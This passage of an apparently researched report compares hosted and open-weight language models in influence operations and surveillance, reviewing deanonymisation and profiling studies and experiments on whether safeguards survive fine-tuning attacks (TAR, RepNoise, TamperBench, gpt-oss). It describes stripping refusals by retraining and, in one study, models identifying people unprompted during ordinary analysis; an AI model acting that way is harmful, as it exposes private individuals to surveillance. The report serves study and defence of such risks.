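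People also did much of the work in the Russian case. The operators secretly controlled a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by these employees. An official denial shows that a false story alarmed the authorities, but not how many people believed it or changed their views. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta similarly considers the effect of foreign influence campaigns on public opinion uncertain, though she accepts that AI can increase their quantity and quality.

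Operators put up with considerable inconvenience to use hosted models. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The Iranian operators needed foreign phone numbers and software to disguise their location. Claude also refused some requests, including one to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator used anonymous sources in the story instead. As Musser expected, many operators seem to prefer a convenient tool even when a less restricted one is free.

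### Why the record favours hosted models

Known cases involving hosted models greatly outnumber those involving open models, but this is weak evidence of how many operations use each kind, because providers see only their own users. Outsiders learn about self-hosted models only from websites, leaked messages or the operators' own statements.

A made-up example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose 100 operations are active, half using hosted models and half using open ones. If providers catch 40% of the first group, they will report 20 cases. If outsiders identify the model in 2% of the second group, they will report one. The public record would then contain 20 hosted cases and one open case, even though the two were equally common. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can calculate the true proportions from the public record.

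Investigators also had better evidence about the operations that used hosted models. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) explains that this provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The same operators discussed pay and whom to hire or fire. For CopyCop, the main evidence about its instructions was a checklist left in one article by mistake.

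Providers also see only part of an operation that uses more than one tool. In the case of the fake research institute, OpenAI could see the social media posts its models had written. It could also tell that its models had not written the website's articles, but not always how the operators had made them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another Russian operation that used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what an operation does with content after it leaves its service, and it relies on public sources and other companies to find out.

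Sharing information helps when operators move from one hosted service to another. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. If an operator moves to a downloaded model, there is no hosting company to receive a tip.

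## Surveillance: tests of profiling and records of use

Surveillance agencies need language models mainly for reading, unlike influence operations, which use them mainly for writing. Police could collect millions of public posts long before language models existed, but people had to read them, often in a foreign language, and decide which ones mattered. Keyword searches save some of this work but miss a protest if people discuss it without using the expected words. A language model can translate each post, sort it by subject and summarise what an account has revealed over several years, for much less than an analyst's wages.

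Researchers have tested models on the harder parts of surveillance, such as guessing a stranger's age or finding the person behind a pseudonym. Open-weight models matched hosted ones in one recent test and did far worse in another. There is less evidence about real surveillance, and most of it comes from Chinese documents, which show what agencies plan or buy more often than what they do.

### Guessing personal details from posts

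Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large test of profiling by language models in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked nine models to guess up to eight details about each user: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The clues were often indirect. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

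GPT-4, a hosted model, guessed correctly 85.5% of the time. Among the open-weight models, Llama 2 70B was right 66% of the time and the much smaller Llama 2 7B 51%. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from about 63% for income to 98% for sex. Its 86% for location is probably more impressive than its 98% for sex, because it had to name a place without a list of options.

These scores measure agreement with the researchers, since nobody had asked the Reddit users for their real details. The researchers read each profile, recorded what they thought was true and kept the 1,066 labels they felt reasonably certain about. Unlike the models, they could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. If a user had misled both the researchers and the model, the guess still counted as correct.

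An accuracy of 85% per detail also leaves many errors in full profiles. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4 would get all eight details right for about 29% of people, and Llama 2 70B for about 4%. An advertiser could tolerate these errors, but they might lead a police force to question the wrong person.

The main advantage of using a model was its low cost. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling profiles, or 13 minutes each, and estimated that a model could do the same work 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost. Removing obvious clues protected people only partly. After a commercial tool had deleted names, places, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still identified the person's location 55% of the time.

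*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that tries to show where such guesses come from by linking each one to particular posts. It was right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a set of invented profiles, and 84.6% on another collection, PANDORA. These scores are close to GPT-4's in 2023, but the test material differs, so they don't show that progress has stopped. The system cited evidence for more than 98% of its guesses, and removing the cited posts reduced its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. These citations could help people delete only the posts that reveal personal details, or help an investigator check a guess before acting on it.

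### Finding the person behind an account

Deanonymisation means working out who wrote an anonymous text or who runs a pseudonymous account. It goes further than profiling, which might reveal that somebody is a nurse in her forties in Leeds but not her name. Researchers usually report recall, the share of people whom a system correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its proposed names that are right.

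In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the users were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

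In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the system was set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the owners, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. They name only hosted models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Results were much weaker when people revealed less. The researchers also split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets of film discussions and tried to match each user across the sets. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

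The first two experiments probably overstate the risk to a careful dissident, because people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page make little effort to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tested their agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

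Search histories can also reveal who people are. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a hosted Gemini agent 40 histories from search logs released by the internet company AOL. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked histories with repeated searches for the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the rate for a typical user would be lower. Identifying someone this way also links them to any searches they made about illness, debt or divorce.

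### Open and hosted models compared

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the best comparison of open and hosted models. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They then tested 15 combinations of model and settings, most of which could search the web.

The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and the other three used models from Google and OpenAI. An operator using either of these open models would therefore have identified about as many people as one using the best hosted models in the test.

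Wen and Li also tested several defences on 143 of the interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so the scores without a defence are much higher than 48%. The table shows the percentage of people selected models identified.

| Model | Weights | No defence | Names and places masked | False details inserted | Instruction to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 97.2 | 85.3 | 56.6 | 7.0 |
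| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open | 97.2 | 79.0 | 51.7 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | Open | 90.2 | 83.9 | 35.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 42.7 | 35.0 | 14.7 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Hosted | 97.2 | 81.1 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | Hosted | 95.1 | 79.0 | 46.2 | 0.0 |

Masking names and places did little, because an ordinary description of a job, a project and a period of time can identify one person. False details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Instructing the models to protect privacy had the largest average effect, and several open models followed the instruction well. But it offers no protection against someone running their own copy, because that person chooses the model's instructions.

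Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that hosted models were much better than open-weight models at identifying who wrote a text. They gave each model a single text and asked it to name the author, with no web search or list of possible authors. One of their collections contained 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public.

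| Model | Weights | Reviews with the author correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Hosted | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hosted | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Hosted | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 5.4% |

Without web search, a model can identify an author only from what it learned in training, and larger models tend to retain more. Web search makes up for some of that difference, which may be why the open models did so well in Wen and Li's test. Without search, the three strongest open models in that test identified only 15% to 28% of people. The two studies also tested different sets of hosted models. Wen and Li didn't test the newest Claude models, which came first and second in Desai and colleagues' experiment.

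The 5.4% figure is probably a poor guide to what the best open models can do, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only open model Desai and colleagues asked to name people. In their test of whether models could tell human prose from machine prose, the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 71%. Kimi might well have named more reviewers, but nobody has published that comparison.

Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, compared with 2% for users who had been inactive there. It named none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar. A journalist or campaigner who publishes constantly is therefore at much greater risk of being identified than somebody who posts anonymously once and has written little else online.

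Even Wen and Li's 48% shouldn't be taken as the chance of identifying an ordinary person, because everyone in their sample had a public presence online, which is where the interviews came from. When they used a cheaper model to search all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since some people may have been identifiable without leaving enough evidence to confirm it.

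### False matches

A system that names the wrong person can do more harm than one that gives no answer. Across six of the stronger configurations in Wen and Li's test, 55% to 82% of the proposed names were wrong. When the researchers kept only the names in which a model expressed high confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

A model's stated confidence isn't always a good way to filter out wrong answers. Without web search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right only 55% of the time when it reported very high confidence, down from 99% with search. Desai and colleagues found a similar weakness in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in about 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2. An agency could therefore get a tool that finds many people but also misidentifies many others, depending on which open model it downloads and how it sets it up.

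The number of false matches also depends on how many of the people an agency checks have a match at all. Suppose it tries to link anonymous accounts to a list of known activists. Most accounts will belong to somebody who isn't on the list, and the system should then give no name. Lermen and colleagues express precision as:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match on the list. When an account has a match, T is the chance of finding it and M is the chance of choosing the wrong person. F is the chance of naming somebody when there is no match.

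A hypothetical system might find the right person half the time (T = 50%), pick the wrong one 5% of the time (M = 5%) and raise a false alarm for 2% of accounts with no match (F = 2%).

| Accounts with a match on the list | Proposed names that are right |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |

The same system looks excellent in a laboratory test where every account has a match, but if only one account in a hundred had one, four out of five of the matches it reported would be false.

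Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. That precision would require no more than about one false alarm per million accounts, which is hard to establish from their test of about 5,000 accounts without a match. A false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 could easily have produced no errors in a test of that size, yet it would reduce precision to about 4%. The researchers do warn that their estimates become unstable when matches are rare.

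### Operation "Peer Review"

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of somebody trying to build a surveillance tool on an open-weight model. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts. It judged that they had probably originated in China, partly because their users wrote in Chinese and kept to mainland business hours. Some of the accounts were used to prepare sales material for a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, and another was used to fix code that appeared to run the product.

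That code most often named Llama 3.1 8B as the model that would analyse posts and write text, along with a program for running it locally. The same user also mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model. Meta releases Llama 3.1 8B under licence conditions.

| OpenAI saw | The operators claimed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to write and edit sales material | The tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit | Whether the tool worked |
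| Requests to fix code naming Llama 3.1 8B | It looked for calls to attend human-rights protests | Whether, how or where anyone ran the code |
| Requests to translate and analyse images, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests | Its findings had gone to Chinese embassies, and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom | Whether anyone received such reports |

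OpenAI could not verify the claims in the middle column, and people selling a product have reason to exaggerate its customers and successes. But the requests to translate protest announcements show that someone in the group was interested in the subject, whether or not the tool worked. OpenAI found no evidence that the tool ran on its own models.

The tool came to light because its developers used ChatGPT to debug it. If they had written the code themselves or used a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have seen it. ChatGPT may have been worth the risk of exposure in early 2025, but the best open models now trail hosted ones by only a few months, so a similar team today would have less reason to let an American company read its code.

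### DeepSeek in the Chinese military and police

Chinese agencies have been more open about their use of DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) examined a procurement website run by the Chinese military. Over six months, they found dozens of documents that explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. The website publishes around 25,000 notices a day, so these documents represent a tiny share of military purchasing, though the public notices may not include sensitive projects.

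These contracts show that the military is paying for DeepSeek tools, but not that it uses them to watch people. Many of the applications military researchers propose are for drones, electronic warfare or advising commanders. Some researchers also doubt that the models are ready, citing unstable answers and tests with very small samples.

Police forces are trying out DeepSeek to combine case records, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau say most of these projects are still pilots. They also say police use the model mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is plausible, but they cite a book from 2024, and DeepSeek spread through Chinese government offices in 2025, so the book can't be evidence of how police use it now.

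They also describe police building DeepSeek into video systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. Their source is an article in a Chinese policing journal about what AI could contribute, with DeepSeek as its example. DeepSeek's best-known models at the time, V3 and R1, worked only with text, so recognising a face would have required other software or one of the company's less prominent image models.

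### Prisons, prosecutors and minority languages

A study of AI and human rights in China by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, found more specific statements of use. The study, *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), drew on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and official announcements.

In March 2025 the prison administration of Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners, combining their personal characteristics, communications, family background and risk assessments to predict their behaviour. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan said it was using DeepSeek to plan treatment. Its platform combines files, conversation records and behavioural data, and alerts staff to unusual changes in emotion.

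Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to their AI tools in the same month. Their case-handling system can review evidence and recommend sentences. If a prosecutor wants to depart from its recommendation, for example by not bringing charges, the system prompts them for an explanation and an approval form. The system also uses other language models, so it isn't clear which of these tasks DeepSeek does.

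Such announcements are better evidence than a plan or a tender, but they come from the agencies themselves. China's government is urging public bodies to adopt AI, which gives local officials a reason to make a small trial sound like a working system. The Fujian and Wuhan statements also include no error rates. A prisoner whom the software wrongly marks as dangerous would have little chance of challenging that label.

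The best-documented system in ASPI's study is Shanghai's 206 System, which the Chinese company iFlyTek developed. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access confirmed that it used more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to inform decisions on arrest and bail. It went into service in 2019, before large language models were widely available, so this kind of profiling didn't depend on them.

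Language is a practical limit on open models. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models in China perform poorly in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, because there is little commercial demand. The state is therefore funding a government laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated goal of a platform that monitors online opinion and gives early warnings. This is still a research programme, but Ryan and colleagues also mention a DeepSeek service in the border city of Khorgos that answers questions about government services in Uyghur and Kazakh, so the language limit may not last.

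Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that, even in Chinese, companies still rely on people to interpret satire, coded language and changes in what is politically sensitive. A surveillance system would need to interpret the same things if its targets knew they were being watched.

### Camera networks

Reports about AI surveillance in China often concern camera systems, and the role of open-weight language models in these systems is much less clear. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises an investigation by the *Financial Times*, which reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people in the industry. Local authorities are upgrading millions of old cameras with AI from companies such as Hikvision and Huawei.

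The newer equipment can raise an alarm when a crowd forms or a car moves erratically. Hikvision's latest products also let officers search recordings using a written description, such as a woman in a red hat. A Hikvision manager told the newspaper that police no longer had to look through the footage themselves, but this is the supplier's own claim. One local tender asked for about 175 cameras with video analysis, and another, from police in Datong, listed cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. Tenders show what agencies want to buy, but don't prove that the cameras are in place or work as advertised.

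The Decoder does not name an open-weight model in any of these systems. Some of the software may contain one, since companies can build an open model into a product without saying so. Until someone shows that it does, the camera upgrades are evidence only about AI surveillance in general.

| System | AI involved | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qianyue monitoring tool | Llama 3.1 8B named in code | Unfinished or working code, use unknown |
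| Military tools | DeepSeek | Tenders and contracts |
| Police assistance | DeepSeek | Pilots |
| Fujian prisons and Wuhan rehabilitation centre | DeepSeek | Agencies' statements that they use it |
| Shanghai prosecutors' case system | DeepSeek and other language models | Reported use, DeepSeek's exact role unclear |
| Shanghai's 206 System | iFlyTek software | Study by academics with inside access |
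| Minority-language monitoring | Models from a state laboratory | Research programme |
| Camera upgrades | Hikvision and Huawei products | Tenders and company statements |

### What open weights add, in China and elsewhere

Chinese state agencies would probably have capable language models even if nobody published weights, because they could buy them from Chinese companies. Open weights are a convenience that lets them, for example, run DeepSeek on a closed police network. Withholding an American model, such as one of Meta's, would now make even less difference to Chinese police, since the strongest open models are Chinese.

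Open weights could matter more to a small contractor, or to a government without its own AI industry, but the evidence is patchy. In one documented case outside China, an Emirati-linked operator compiled files on critics, but used Claude, a hosted model. If a security agency ran Llama or DeepSeek on its own servers, researchers would have to learn about it through tenders, leaks or former employees.

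Ryan and colleagues mention that Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs, some of them built on language models, to sort cases, find precedents and draft documents. None of these uses is surveillance, but software that sorts and summarises court files could do the same with police files on activists, and a tender for police software might look identical to one for court software.

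### Why refusals offer little protection

Most of the work in a surveillance project looks like ordinary office work, such as summarising customer reviews or preparing a digest of local news for an embassy press officer. A police force might ask a model to summarise what people are saying about next Saturday's march, which is much the same kind of request, and a local shopkeeper might have an innocent reason to ask for the same summary.

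Models have rarely refused, even when the purpose was plain. In Staab and colleagues' test, Llama 2 refused none of the requests to guess personal details, while Google's models refused 10.7%, often because the comments touched on subjects such as domestic violence. Desai and colleagues report that the two Claude models refused most often in their experiments, but on fewer than 2% of texts. Fable 5.2 refused much more often when they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, giving no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the ordinary programming interface. The software around a model can therefore change how often it refuses, and anyone who self-hosts a model chooses that software.

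A model can also identify a person without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models ordinary analytical tasks using pairs of invented datasets, one anonymous and one with names. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A privacy instruction reduced this behaviour but also made the models worse at the legitimate task.

Withholding a name doesn't always protect the person. In Wen and Li's experiment with privacy instructions, 58% of the responses that left out the name still described the person in revealing detail. In 37%, the name had already appeared in the model's search results.

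Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block deanonymisation, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which all have innocent uses. A provider may still notice a suspicious pattern of use, as OpenAI did with "Peer Review", but only on its own service. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit bulk downloads of users' posts and detect automated collection. These measures would slow surveillance with any model, but they wouldn't protect posts that somebody has already copied.

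Open models can also help people stay anonymous. Wen and Li trained a small one, Qwen 2.5 7B, to find the passages in an interview most likely to identify the speaker. Deleting those passages cut models' average success rate at identifying speakers from 75% to 35%. The usual masking of names and places cut it only to 62%. A whistleblower could run a model of that size on a personal computer, without sending the unedited text to a company.

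## Experiments on whether built-in safeguards survive tampering

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo ordinary refusal training, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Their experiments mostly concern refusals of openly harmful requests, or knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. None of the experiments below measured whether a safeguard can limit persuasion, rewriting or summarising, so their implications for influence operations and surveillance are partly inferred.

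### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling how the model processes a dangerous subject internally. The model then goes through hundreds of rounds of a second kind of training:

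1. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the safeguard has failed in the copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its ordinary abilities intact.

The training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = a × (failure of the safeguard after simulated attacks) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The weights a and b set the balance between the two aims. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, a was four times b.

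How well the safeguard worked depended on how training measured the attacker's failure. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack (each step is one small adjustment of the weights), and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding the model when the attacked copy was uncertain, spreading its predictions over many possible next words.

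TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 28 attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best alternative, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge before attack, without and with TAR |
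|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 57.2 | 31.3 | 67.3 and 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 42.3 | 27.6 | 68.2 and 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.4 | 29.5 | 68.2 and 55.8 |

Some of the attacks lasted 5,000 steps, although the simulated attacks in training lasted only 64. The claim that TAR withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning is based on these longer attacks. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10 to 12 points. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of the 28 attacks, which used a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, succeeded. They expected future work to fix this easily.

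TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The refusal result is more relevant to disinformation because developers have no list of dangerous facts to remove, but can at least train a model to refuse requests for propaganda.

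### The durability study

Qi, Wei and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, mostly using the kinds of attack that each was supposed to withstand. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a model protected this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

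Repeating the tests changed the results. Fine-tuning involves randomness, which the original test of RepNoise had switched off. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times. In two of the three versions of the attack, the most successful run made the model protected by RepNoise almost as harmful as the same model with no defence. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back to about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful of five runs raised accuracy above 60% for all three attacks, close to the accuracy of the unprotected model.

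The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything. But an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack worked one time in five, five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues objected to TAR's averaging results over 28 attacks for the same reason. A good average can hide the few attacks that work, and 20 of the 28 were variations on one approach.

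The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a different, widely used training program or slightly changed the training settings. They got past an early version of TAR without tampering. When they put the biosecurity questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, its accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. A later version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

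These results also cast doubt on whether such methods remove knowledge from a model. Qi and colleagues largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers by training it on a small set of harmless examples, and restored much of the TAR model's biosecurity knowledge by training it on material that the safeguard was meant to leave alone. Training on unrelated material shouldn't bring back knowledge that is gone, so the defences had apparently only made it harder to reach.

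Qi and colleagues want developers to limit their claims about durable safeguards, as makers of safes do, but don't conclude that such safeguards are impossible. One common rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the safe isn't unbreakable. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view of the wider field. Defences are often reported to resist thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers test them, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

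### TamperBench and TamperTest

Disputes like this are hard to settle when every team designs its own tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which included special defences. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 variations and reported the most damaging one. A separate model scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

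Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. Without this rule, an attack could look successful just because it left the model so damaged that it agreed to everything. In one case, unrestricted tampering cut the general score of Qwen3 8B from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged is unlikely to be much use to a criminal.

Even with the rule, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in preliminary tests, larger models showed no sign of being more resistant. The same type of attack raised harmfulness to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

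The published TAR model was the most resistant of the five defended models, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended version's. But it scored only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the difference came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. None reliably resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

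Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure what happens during an attack as well as at the end. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both models end up in the same state. At regular intervals they calculate:

score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The researchers then plot the score over the course of the attack and take the area under the curve. Their published results all lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to divide this area by the length of the attack, which gives an average score.

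Three invented models show how this works. Each is measured at the start, middle and end of an attack.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Score at each point | Average over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fails late | 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.60 throughout | 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.375 |
| B, fails early | 0.70, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 throughout | 0.42, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.285 |
| C, safe but damaged | 0.75 throughout | 0.20 throughout | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.150 |

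Model A averages 0.42 over the first half and 0.33 over the second, or 0.375 overall. Measuring only at the start and end would give A and B the same score. Model C keeps its safeguard to the end but scores worst because the score is multiplied by capability, which is low for C.

The TAR model came last of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, for the same reason as model C. Its overall score was 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety of 0.917 is suspiciously high, because guessing on four-option questions would give 0.75. The model got fewer answers right than chance, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

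The top model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, scored 0.358 with no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest its carefully produced synthetic training data may explain this. A Llama 3 8B model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test and two slightly different base models, that gap is too small to show the defence worked. The score also doesn't distinguish a model that protects dangerous knowledge from one that never had much, so it is better for comparing versions of one model than for ranking unrelated ones.

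Both benchmarks deal mainly with retraining, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards built to resist it remain brittle under forms of tampering that take fewer resources and need no retraining.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch that differed only in their data and safeguards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

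Their filter had two stages. A program first looked for terms associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further checking. The researchers then used a small language model to choose which of the rest to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biosecurity questions.

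The filtered models still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material.

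A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching filtered models false biology by training them on documents rewritten to include deliberate errors, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

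The experiment was limited to small models that were weaker than other open models of their size and not trained as chatbots. The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biosecurity test, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even so, the large contrast with TAR suggests that it is easier to keep a model from learning something than to hide it afterwards.

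### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Most developers test only the model they are about to release, without testing how others could modify it. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be harmful before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b.

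The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of the model that no longer refused requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with some care the model kept its general abilities.

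The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On further tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

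The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The model improved slightly on professional-level exercises, but the change was within the margin of error. Without hints, every model scored zero on tests that required a complete attack on a simulated network. The original gpt-oss refused none of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove.

OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in the model's training data, with little apparent effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but they removed nearly everything that their filter flagged, while OpenAI used an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The remaining material may have been enough for the model to learn the subject. Casper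 and colleagues likewise conclude that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how developers do it.

Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss added only a small marginal risk. They didn't retrain the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, and gpt-oss probably added even less risk than they estimated. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

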